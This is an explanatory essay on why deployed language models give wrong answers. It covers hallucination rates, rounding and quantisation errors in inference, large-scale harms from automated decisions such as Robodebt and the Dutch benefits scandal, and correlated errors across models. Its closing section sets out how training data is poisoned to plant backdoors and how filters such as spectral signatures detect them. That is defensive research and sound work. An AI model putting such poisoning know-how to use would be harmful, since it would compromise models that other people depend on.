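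Newer models don't always abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 on the older questions (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). The shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, it would have fallen. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol (51% versus 92%), with no loss of accuracy. A developer can evidently cut guessing a great deal without making a model less knowledgeable, as the theory predicts.

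Scoring has also begun to change. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5%. This gives developers some reason to train models to abstain, though the new scoring may not have caused Astra's improvement.

These rates don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues made the questions hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. Most people ask easier questions, and many chatbots can search the web. The results are more relevant to someone who asks about an obscure regulation or a rarely used drug, where the model may have seen the answer once or not at all.

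## Numerical shortcuts in running a model

A model with good parameters can still give a wrong answer if the computer running it does the arithmetic inexactly. Each token takes billions of multiplications and additions. Companies speed these up by rounding numbers, storing parameters in fewer bits, and replacing some exact operations with approximate ones. The resulting error is usually too small to notice, but it can be large for particular requests, tasks or languages.

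### Rounding and the choice of the next token

Computers store most of these numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent for the scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three decimal digits, where the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Real formats use binary digits. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 23 of them after the leading 1, while bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only 7. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are therefore 1/512 apart.

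A sampling program picks each new token using the probabilities the model assigns. If a setting called the temperature is zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Otherwise it draws at random, usually after discarding unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling adds tokens in order from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99.

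Suppose token A has a probability of 0.3340 and token B has 0.3335. In fp32, A ranks first. In this range, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds both probabilities to 171/512, or about 0.33398. A part of the program that works in bf16 then has a tie and may pick B. A worse error occurs if one part finds the highest probability in fp32, 0.3340, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. Both stored values are below 0.3340, so the program discards even the most likely token.

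### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a chain of events that began with such a mismatch. In December 2024 the company found that its Claude models, running on Google's TPU chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Claude computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but part of the chip works natively in fp32. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to fp32. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround.

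On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, *approximate top-k*, which finds the most likely tokens quickly by tolerating mistakes among the least likely ones. Those mistakes should hardly affect the text, since the program seldom picks such tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and sometimes left out the most likely token.

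The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result could change depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The engineers also found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so they switched to it. They moved some other operations to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

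Two other faults overlapped with this one, and accounts of the incident can easily run them together.

| Fault | What happened | Models | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from August 5 | Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Token corruption, from August 25 | A misconfiguration gave high probability to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No share published |
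| Approximate top-k, from August 26 | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No share published |

The routing error, which accounts for the 16%, had nothing to do with rounding. The token corruption involved a performance optimisation, but Anthropic doesn't say that inexact arithmetic caused it.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and had released changes to small groups first. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. If a fault affected 1% of requests and ruined half of those answers, accuracy would fall by half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a score of 90% on 1,000 questions. Users noticed the faults before the tests detected them, but their reports were confusing because each fault had different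 symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to evaluate quality continuously in production.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes commenter Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The criticism seems fair, since comparing an approximate top-k with an exact one takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of an answer. But whether this bug appeared depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of the operation by itself might have passed.

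### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Servers process requests in batches. The batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Just above 1, bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the program adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

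The answer to a question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse. But in *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated in batches and found that after one token differs, the rest of the text usually diverges too.

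*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the final answer changes when two models are given the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the answer changed on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Batching therefore made some answers depend on server load without making the model noticeably worse on average. A fault that drops the most likely token, by contrast, should spoil answers far more often than it corrects them.

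The variation can look much larger on a small test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. That test has 30 questions, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Rounding affects reasoning models more because they write very long answers, so there are more places where it can change a token.

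Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another recomputes their probabilities. In a test by Xin and colleagues on a small model, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 when the two programs' arithmetic differed, but didn't collapse when it matched exactly.

Making answers repeatable used to slow serving considerably. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the serving program's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch by 56%. Detent fixes the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic, and takes only 4–17% longer per token than standard serving. Repeatability makes faults much easier to investigate, but the rounding error is still there and is the same every time.

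### Quantisation

*Quantisation* rounds parameters much more coarsely than bf16 does, usually storing each in 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, those values can be 0.1 apart, and 0.23 becomes 0.2. But if the group also contains a parameter of 7, the values must be about 0.5 apart to cover the range. If zero is one of them, 0.23 becomes 0. Quantisation methods differ in how they handle such outliers and how they round.

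Average accuracy losses are small at 8 bits and often at 4. In *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) found that an 8-bit floating-point format was essentially lossless, 8-bit integers lost 1–3% per task, and storing only the parameters in 4 bits did about as well as the 8-bit integers. The study ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) collected published results for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. On the full version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, every 8-bit version scored within 0.77 points of the original, and versions with 4-bit integer parameters lost 0.43 to 1.43 points. Many of the published differences were small enough to be due to chance.

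Below 4 bits, losses grow quickly, especially in small models. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of their above-chance performance models kept after quantization. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family with one common method.

| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 100.7% | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
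| 4 billion | 100.1% | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 14 billion | 100.1% | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

The loss in performance depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. At 3 bits, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 91.2% of its performance with the best method and 37.9% with plain rounding. Performance generally fell more on knowledge and reasoning than on common sense.

### Losses in particular tasks and languages

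An average can hide a severe loss on one kind of task. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and with long written answers. The two 8-bit quantisation methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The weakest 4-bit method, the default in some popular software, cut Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 points on a task of finding facts in long multilingual texts. The same method raised Qwen-2.5 72B's accuracy on that task by 0.6 points. Quantisation can also change how often a model answers. When asked for biographies, the same Llama model gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers before 4-bit quantisation and 52% after.

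Losses were often larger in languages other than English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, reduced a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits with a method that uses sample text to choose the rounding. The samples were in English, as is common. Perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 1.64 in French and 4.37 in Arabic. The English samples are probably part of the cause, since *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that samples from several languages consistently work better than English alone.

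The sample text can't be the whole cause, because *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found unequal losses across languages with a 4-bit method that uses none. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, one small Gemma 4 model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English, but only 3.9 in Hindi. A Qwen 3.5 model of similar size lost only 2.7 in Arabic. Mekala and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for non-Latin scripts, and Thomas cites a study of a 70-billion-parameter model that found no extra harm outside English. So a company can't predict the loss from the language alone and has to test each combination of model, method and language.

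Customers may not know that a model has been quantised. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their output differed statistically from the expected output. Quantisation is only one possible cause of such differences. *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*, from the company behind the open Kimi models, reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of other companies, but attributes many of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

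Short tests may not reveal these differences. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of accessing DeepSeek models. A service's deviation from the reference version had little detectable relation to its score on a set of hard science questions. But for services whose most extreme deviations were large, success on command-line tasks fell as the tasks required more output. This is only a correlation across seven services, but it is plausible because a single bad step can make an agent fail a long task.

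### The case for approximation

Without approximation, far fewer people could run large models. At 16 bits, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which requires at least two 80-gigabyte chips. At 4 bits they take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on one. Quantisation can also make a model faster. Kadvani and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model ran 2.12 times as fast with 4-bit parameters when it handled one request at a time, because the chip had less data to read from memory for each token. With 256 requests at once, a 12-billion-parameter model still used less memory but ran only 2% faster. The chip read the parameters once for the whole batch, so its speed was limited by the arithmetic, which was still done in 16 bits.

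The realistic alternative to a quantised model is often a smaller one. In Soualhi's results, the larger Gemma model at 4 bits outscored the smaller one at 16 bits in all eight languages, even in Arabic (37.2% versus 36.9%). The larger Qwen model did the same in seven of the eight, though in Hindi both versions scored far below chance. A company that refused to quantise could therefore serve many of its users worse.

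These results justify 8-bit parameters for most purposes, and 4-bit parameters where the company has tested them on its own tasks and languages. Approximate top-k was also reasonable at first, since it saved a lot of time and the errors it was designed to allow were harmless. A bug in the operation caused the damage, and by the time Anthropic found it, exact top-k had become fast enough to use.

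## How one fault reaches millions of people

A fault in a model does more damage when the system handles a huge number of cases, when it searches for something rare, when other decision-makers use similar models, and when its outputs influence later data and decisions. The same is true of simple rules that involve no machine learning, such as the one behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Billions of searches

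Google places AI-written summaries, or AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to run 4,326 Google searches using OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

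Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, so a 9% error rate could mean hundreds of billions of wrong answers. TechSpot estimates more than 57 million an hour, or about 500 billion a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimates 225 billion a year, less than half as many. TechSpot doesn't explain its calculation, but the assumptions in the table reproduce its figure.

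| Estimate | Searches with a summary | Summaries that are wrong | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the share of searches that show a summary. Both also assume that SimpleQA questions are typical of what people search for. Google spokesman Ned Adriance disputed this, saying that the study "has serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect real searches. The second objection is strong because, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong. The error rate on ordinary searches is therefore probably lower. A bigger sample of the same questions wouldn't settle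 this, because it would only reduce the standard error, which is already about 0.4 percentage points. Oumi also graded the answers with an AI model, which can make mistakes too. But even if only 1% of summaries were wrong, Chandler's other assumptions would give 25 billion wrong answers a year.

Most of these errors probably do no harm. One wrong answer in the test, for example, said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. An error hurts someone only if they believe it, act on it and end up worse off. If one error in a million caused real harm, 225 billion errors would cause 225,000 cases a year, and if one in a billion did, they would cause 225. Oumi didn't measure what share of errors cause harm, so we can't work out from its results how many people the summaries harm. Nor did it measure how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary search results,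 which are also sometimes wrong.

In the test, the answers did become harder to check. Among correct answers, the share whose linked pages didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. So although accuracy improved, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Few people check anyway. According to Pew Research Center figures that Chandler cites, people who saw a summary clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits.

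### When most of the people flagged are innocent

A system that searches for something rare can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a benefits office screens 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. If its system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
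|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 |

The system classifies 95% of claims correctly, but only 900 of the 5,850 claims it flags are fraudulent, or about 15%. In general, if b is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the *base rate*), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

Better detection barely helps, since catching every fraud would raise the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent to only 17%. To raise that share to half, the office would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%. The base rate matters just as much. If 10% of all claims were fraudulent, two thirds of the claims flagged by the same system would be fraudulent.

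A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. Officials would find 900 frauds by checking the 5,850 flagged claims, compared with about 59 by checking the same number at random. An honest claimant loses little if the check is quick and fair. But if officials treat the flag as proof, they will punish more than five honest people for every fraudster.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that from April 2013 to July 2020 the authority also used a learned model to score applications by risk, and that the model gave higher scores to people with low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such models self-learning, meaning that they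 adjust to new cases without a programmer specifying each change. It also reports that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The arithmetic in the example above applies to any search for a rare offence, though the 15% isn't an estimate for this model.

The model selected people for scrutiny, while officials and the law determined what happened to them next. A parliamentary inquiry found that the law had no hardship clause and that officials dealt with parents in groups rather than as individuals. Officials also wrongly branded parents as deliberate fraudsters and took an "all or nothing" approach, under which a small irregularity could cost a family its whole allowance. In a letter to parliament, the government blamed biased fraud investigations, a lack of humanity, harsh rules and strong political pressure to fight fraud, but did not list the model as a cause. An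 advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner concluded that many parents had got into serious financial trouble through the ordinary working and enforcement of the rules. The inquiry's report, the government's letter and a summary of the committee's conclusion are in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children who in 2012 was told to repay benefits going back to 2008. The bill was more than €100,000, and Politico reports that the ordeal took nine years of her life. The authority didn't start using the model until 2013, so the model can't have caused that demand. The penalties were already ruinous without it, though it may well have made the later choice of families more unfair.

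By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). The recognised parents received about €40,400 each on average. According to a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government had paid more than €1.7 billion in total by then, and about 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000.

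The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. If NRC is right, the true number is at most about 24,000. Sandra Palmen, the responsible minister, calls the account incorrect and incomplete in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the postal records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refuses to reassess everyone, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Both counts cover everyone the authority wronged, and neither shows how many of them the model had flagged.

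### Robodebt

The Australian government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare. The system used a fixed rule rather than one learned from data. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the reported income was lower, the person could get a bill.

Averaging annual income across fortnights works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it can create false debts for someone whose income varies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, without claiming, and then nothing for the other 13 fortnights, when she correctly receives the full A$600. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000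 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$200, so she is treated as having been overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and is charged a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

This is approximation error in the strict sense, because a rule that assumes even earnings can't describe uneven ones, however accurate the tax records are. The rule was also least accurate for the people it was meant for, since many of them claim benefits because their work has stopped or is irregular. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry makes a similar point in The Conversation and adds that students were especially likely to be affected because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

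APO's *Accountability and justice* estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

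The fault was fairly easy to understand. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the findings, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The commission also heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. Either a more accurate calculation or officials acting on the complaints would have prevented most of the false debts.

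### Models that make the same mistakes

A person wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. If each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject the applicant about once in ten million cases. If all ten use the same model, the chance that they all reject the applicant is 20%. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar models *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

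Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

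Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can agree on them more often than chance without sharing a component. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

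*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they seem, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same yes-or-no outcome. Even two independent forecasters would tend to miss in the same direction.

Correlated errors also affect tests in which one model grades another, such as Oumi's. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

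### Shared models in hiring

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. All of them used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. On average, its models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those applicants without further review. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent and every position equally strict, the figure would have been about 3%. The rate was still higher than chance after the team allowed for some positions being stricter than others. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected every time.

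The team compared its results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections by different employers looked independent. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the earlier researchers designed their applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate might fail everywhere even if every employer judged separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. An applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

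Language models may make hiring decisions more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented candidates. The share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Part of this increase probably benefits employers, since post-training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs. But eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

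Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a model. An employer whose first choice takes another job hires the next person on the list, so rejection by one company doesn't mean rejection by all. They add that bias may be easier to find in one model than in many. They take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information, because combining several different judgments can be better than relying on one.

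A simulation by Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when employers' language models rank applicants similarly. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. But when each employer had one job to fill, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the employers used the same model. The best candidates got several offers and could choose between them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random.

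Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of people left out, as long as the number of jobs is fixed. Their argument doesn't apply to fraud detection or medical advice, where falsely accusing or misdiagnosing one person doesn't open a place for someone else. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected every time, because one person's long spell without work does more harm than several short spells spread among different people.

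### Outputs that become evidence

A model's outputs can change the data that its developers later use to train or judge it. Amnesty International describes the Dutch risk model as part of a "discriminatory loop". In an invented example, two groups each make 100,000 claims, and 1% of each group's claims are fraudulent. Officials check 8,000 claims from group A and 2,000 from group B, picked at random within each group, and find 80 frauds in A and 20 in B. If the next model treats every unchecked claim as honest, fraud will look four times as common in group A. If officials then split their checks the same way, they will again find 80 and 20, and each year's data will seem to confirm the difference. If they shift more checks to group A, the apparent gap will grow.

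A human reviewer can break the loop only by judging the case independently. When the Dutch model flagged somebody, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but wasn't told why the model had flagged it. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, 990 honest people remain accused if the reviewer clears 80% of the honest people flagged, but 4,455 do if the reviewer usually defers to the system and clears only 10%.

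Language models can create a similar loop through the web. Their text enters the training data of later models, which in the worst case leads to model collapse. A false answer can return much sooner if somebody posts it on a page that a search system then cites. A single page can be enough for a search system to repeat a false claim. The journalist Thomas Germain published a joke blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. When he searched Google a day later, it put him at the top of its list and cited the competition he had invented.

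Feedback can also limit a shared error. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers, while prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices. At first the models strongly favoured the same carriers, but the market's rules, not the models, determined whether this lasted. For instance, a popular carrier that fills up or raises its prices loses customers to others. When a fraud model wrongly flags someone, nothing similar corrects the error unless the office has a working appeals process.

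### Comparison with human error

People often make more mistakes than the systems that replace them, but their mistakes vary more. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims and a model wrongly refuses 5%. Someone who gets only one decision is better off with the model. But if a second official independently reviews each refusal, only 1% of valid claims are refused twice, while running the same model again on the same information still refuses 5%. A company or government that replaces several separate human judgments with one model should therefore compare how often the whole process fails, including appeals, and not just the error rates for single decisions.

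Human judgments aren't fully independent either. Bone and colleagues cite a study in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants. This varied widely between companies, so an applicant had some chance of finding a fairer one. Dutch parents had no such chance, because the officials they dealt with followed the same harsh rules and so decided about as uniformly as a model would.

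Uniform errors can be easier to undo. Once the Australian government gave up defending income averaging, it could reduce every debt based on it to zero (Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Dutch government had to work out what had happened to each family separately. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it still risked missing its end-of-2027 target for making an offer to every victim entitled to further compensation.

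## Finding poison and limiting its effect

Poisoned data is easiest to remove before training. Once a model has learned from it, the developer has to find the fault among billions of parameters or spend weeks retraining. But poisoned data is also hardest to recognise before training, because it hasn't yet had any effect.

### Records, hashes and delays

A *provenance record* lists where each training document came from, when the developer collected it and how software has processed it since. A developer who learns that a website was malicious can use the record to find everything that came from it, although the record doesn't detect poison itself. The developer can also use it to limit how many documents each site contributes. If the limit is ten, an attacker who needs 250 has to get text onto at least 25 sites. Such a limit gives little protection against poison in public comments, because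 an attacker can post them on thousands of legitimate sites.

A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainer recorded it. Checking hashes therefore protects against someone who buys an expired domain after the dataset's release and replaces the images hosted there, but it doesn't detect images that were altered before the maintainer recorded them.

Delays help against poison that other people will notice. Carlini and colleagues proposed a one-day delay for Wikipedia snapshots. This might cut the share of well-timed malicious edits included in a snapshot from 6.5% to about 0.65%, because editors catch most bad edits within a day. A plausible false statement would probably last longer than ordinary vandalism, so the delay is likely to help less against a careful attacker.

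Deduplication catches repeated documents but not reworded ones. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes its use in large image pipelines. In the pipeline for Meta's DINOv2 model, software that recognises near-copies removed 10–20% of the web images.

### Spectral signatures

Filters that look for poison usually look for *outliers*, examples that differ from the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed an influential version for image classifiers. It works as follows:

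1. The developer trains a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, a program records the network's *representation* of every training image, which is the list of numbers that one of the later layers computes from it.
3. The program subtracts the average representation for that label.
4. It finds the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most.
5. It scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
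6. It removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the developer's upper estimate of the poison, and the developer trains a new network from scratch.

The raw pixels vary too much for this to work. Training makes the poison stand out because the trigger by itself predicts the attacker's label, so the network learns to amplify it. If the average representations of honest and poisoned images are a distance D apart and a share e of the images is poisoned, the gap adds e(1 − e)D² to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

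D² ≥ 6σ²/e

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, D has to be about 11 times σ. The poison then adds about 5.7σ² of variance, far more than the honest images have in any direction.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. The table shows some of the results.

| Attacker's label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left after filtering | Attack success after retraining |
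|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% |

A network trained on clean data makes the same mistakes on 0.1–1.2% of these images, so the attacks had almost completely failed. The filter missed 57 poisoned images in the first row, but these were too few to plant a backdoor. It also removes some clean images. When 250 images are poisoned, it removes 375, so at least 125 of those removed are clean.

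Researchers have since applied the method to models of computer code (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, 2025). Pretraining is a much harder case because web text has no labels to group it by and the poison is far rarer. At the 0.00016% poison rate of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the condition requires D to be about 1,900 times σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

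### Poison that looks normal

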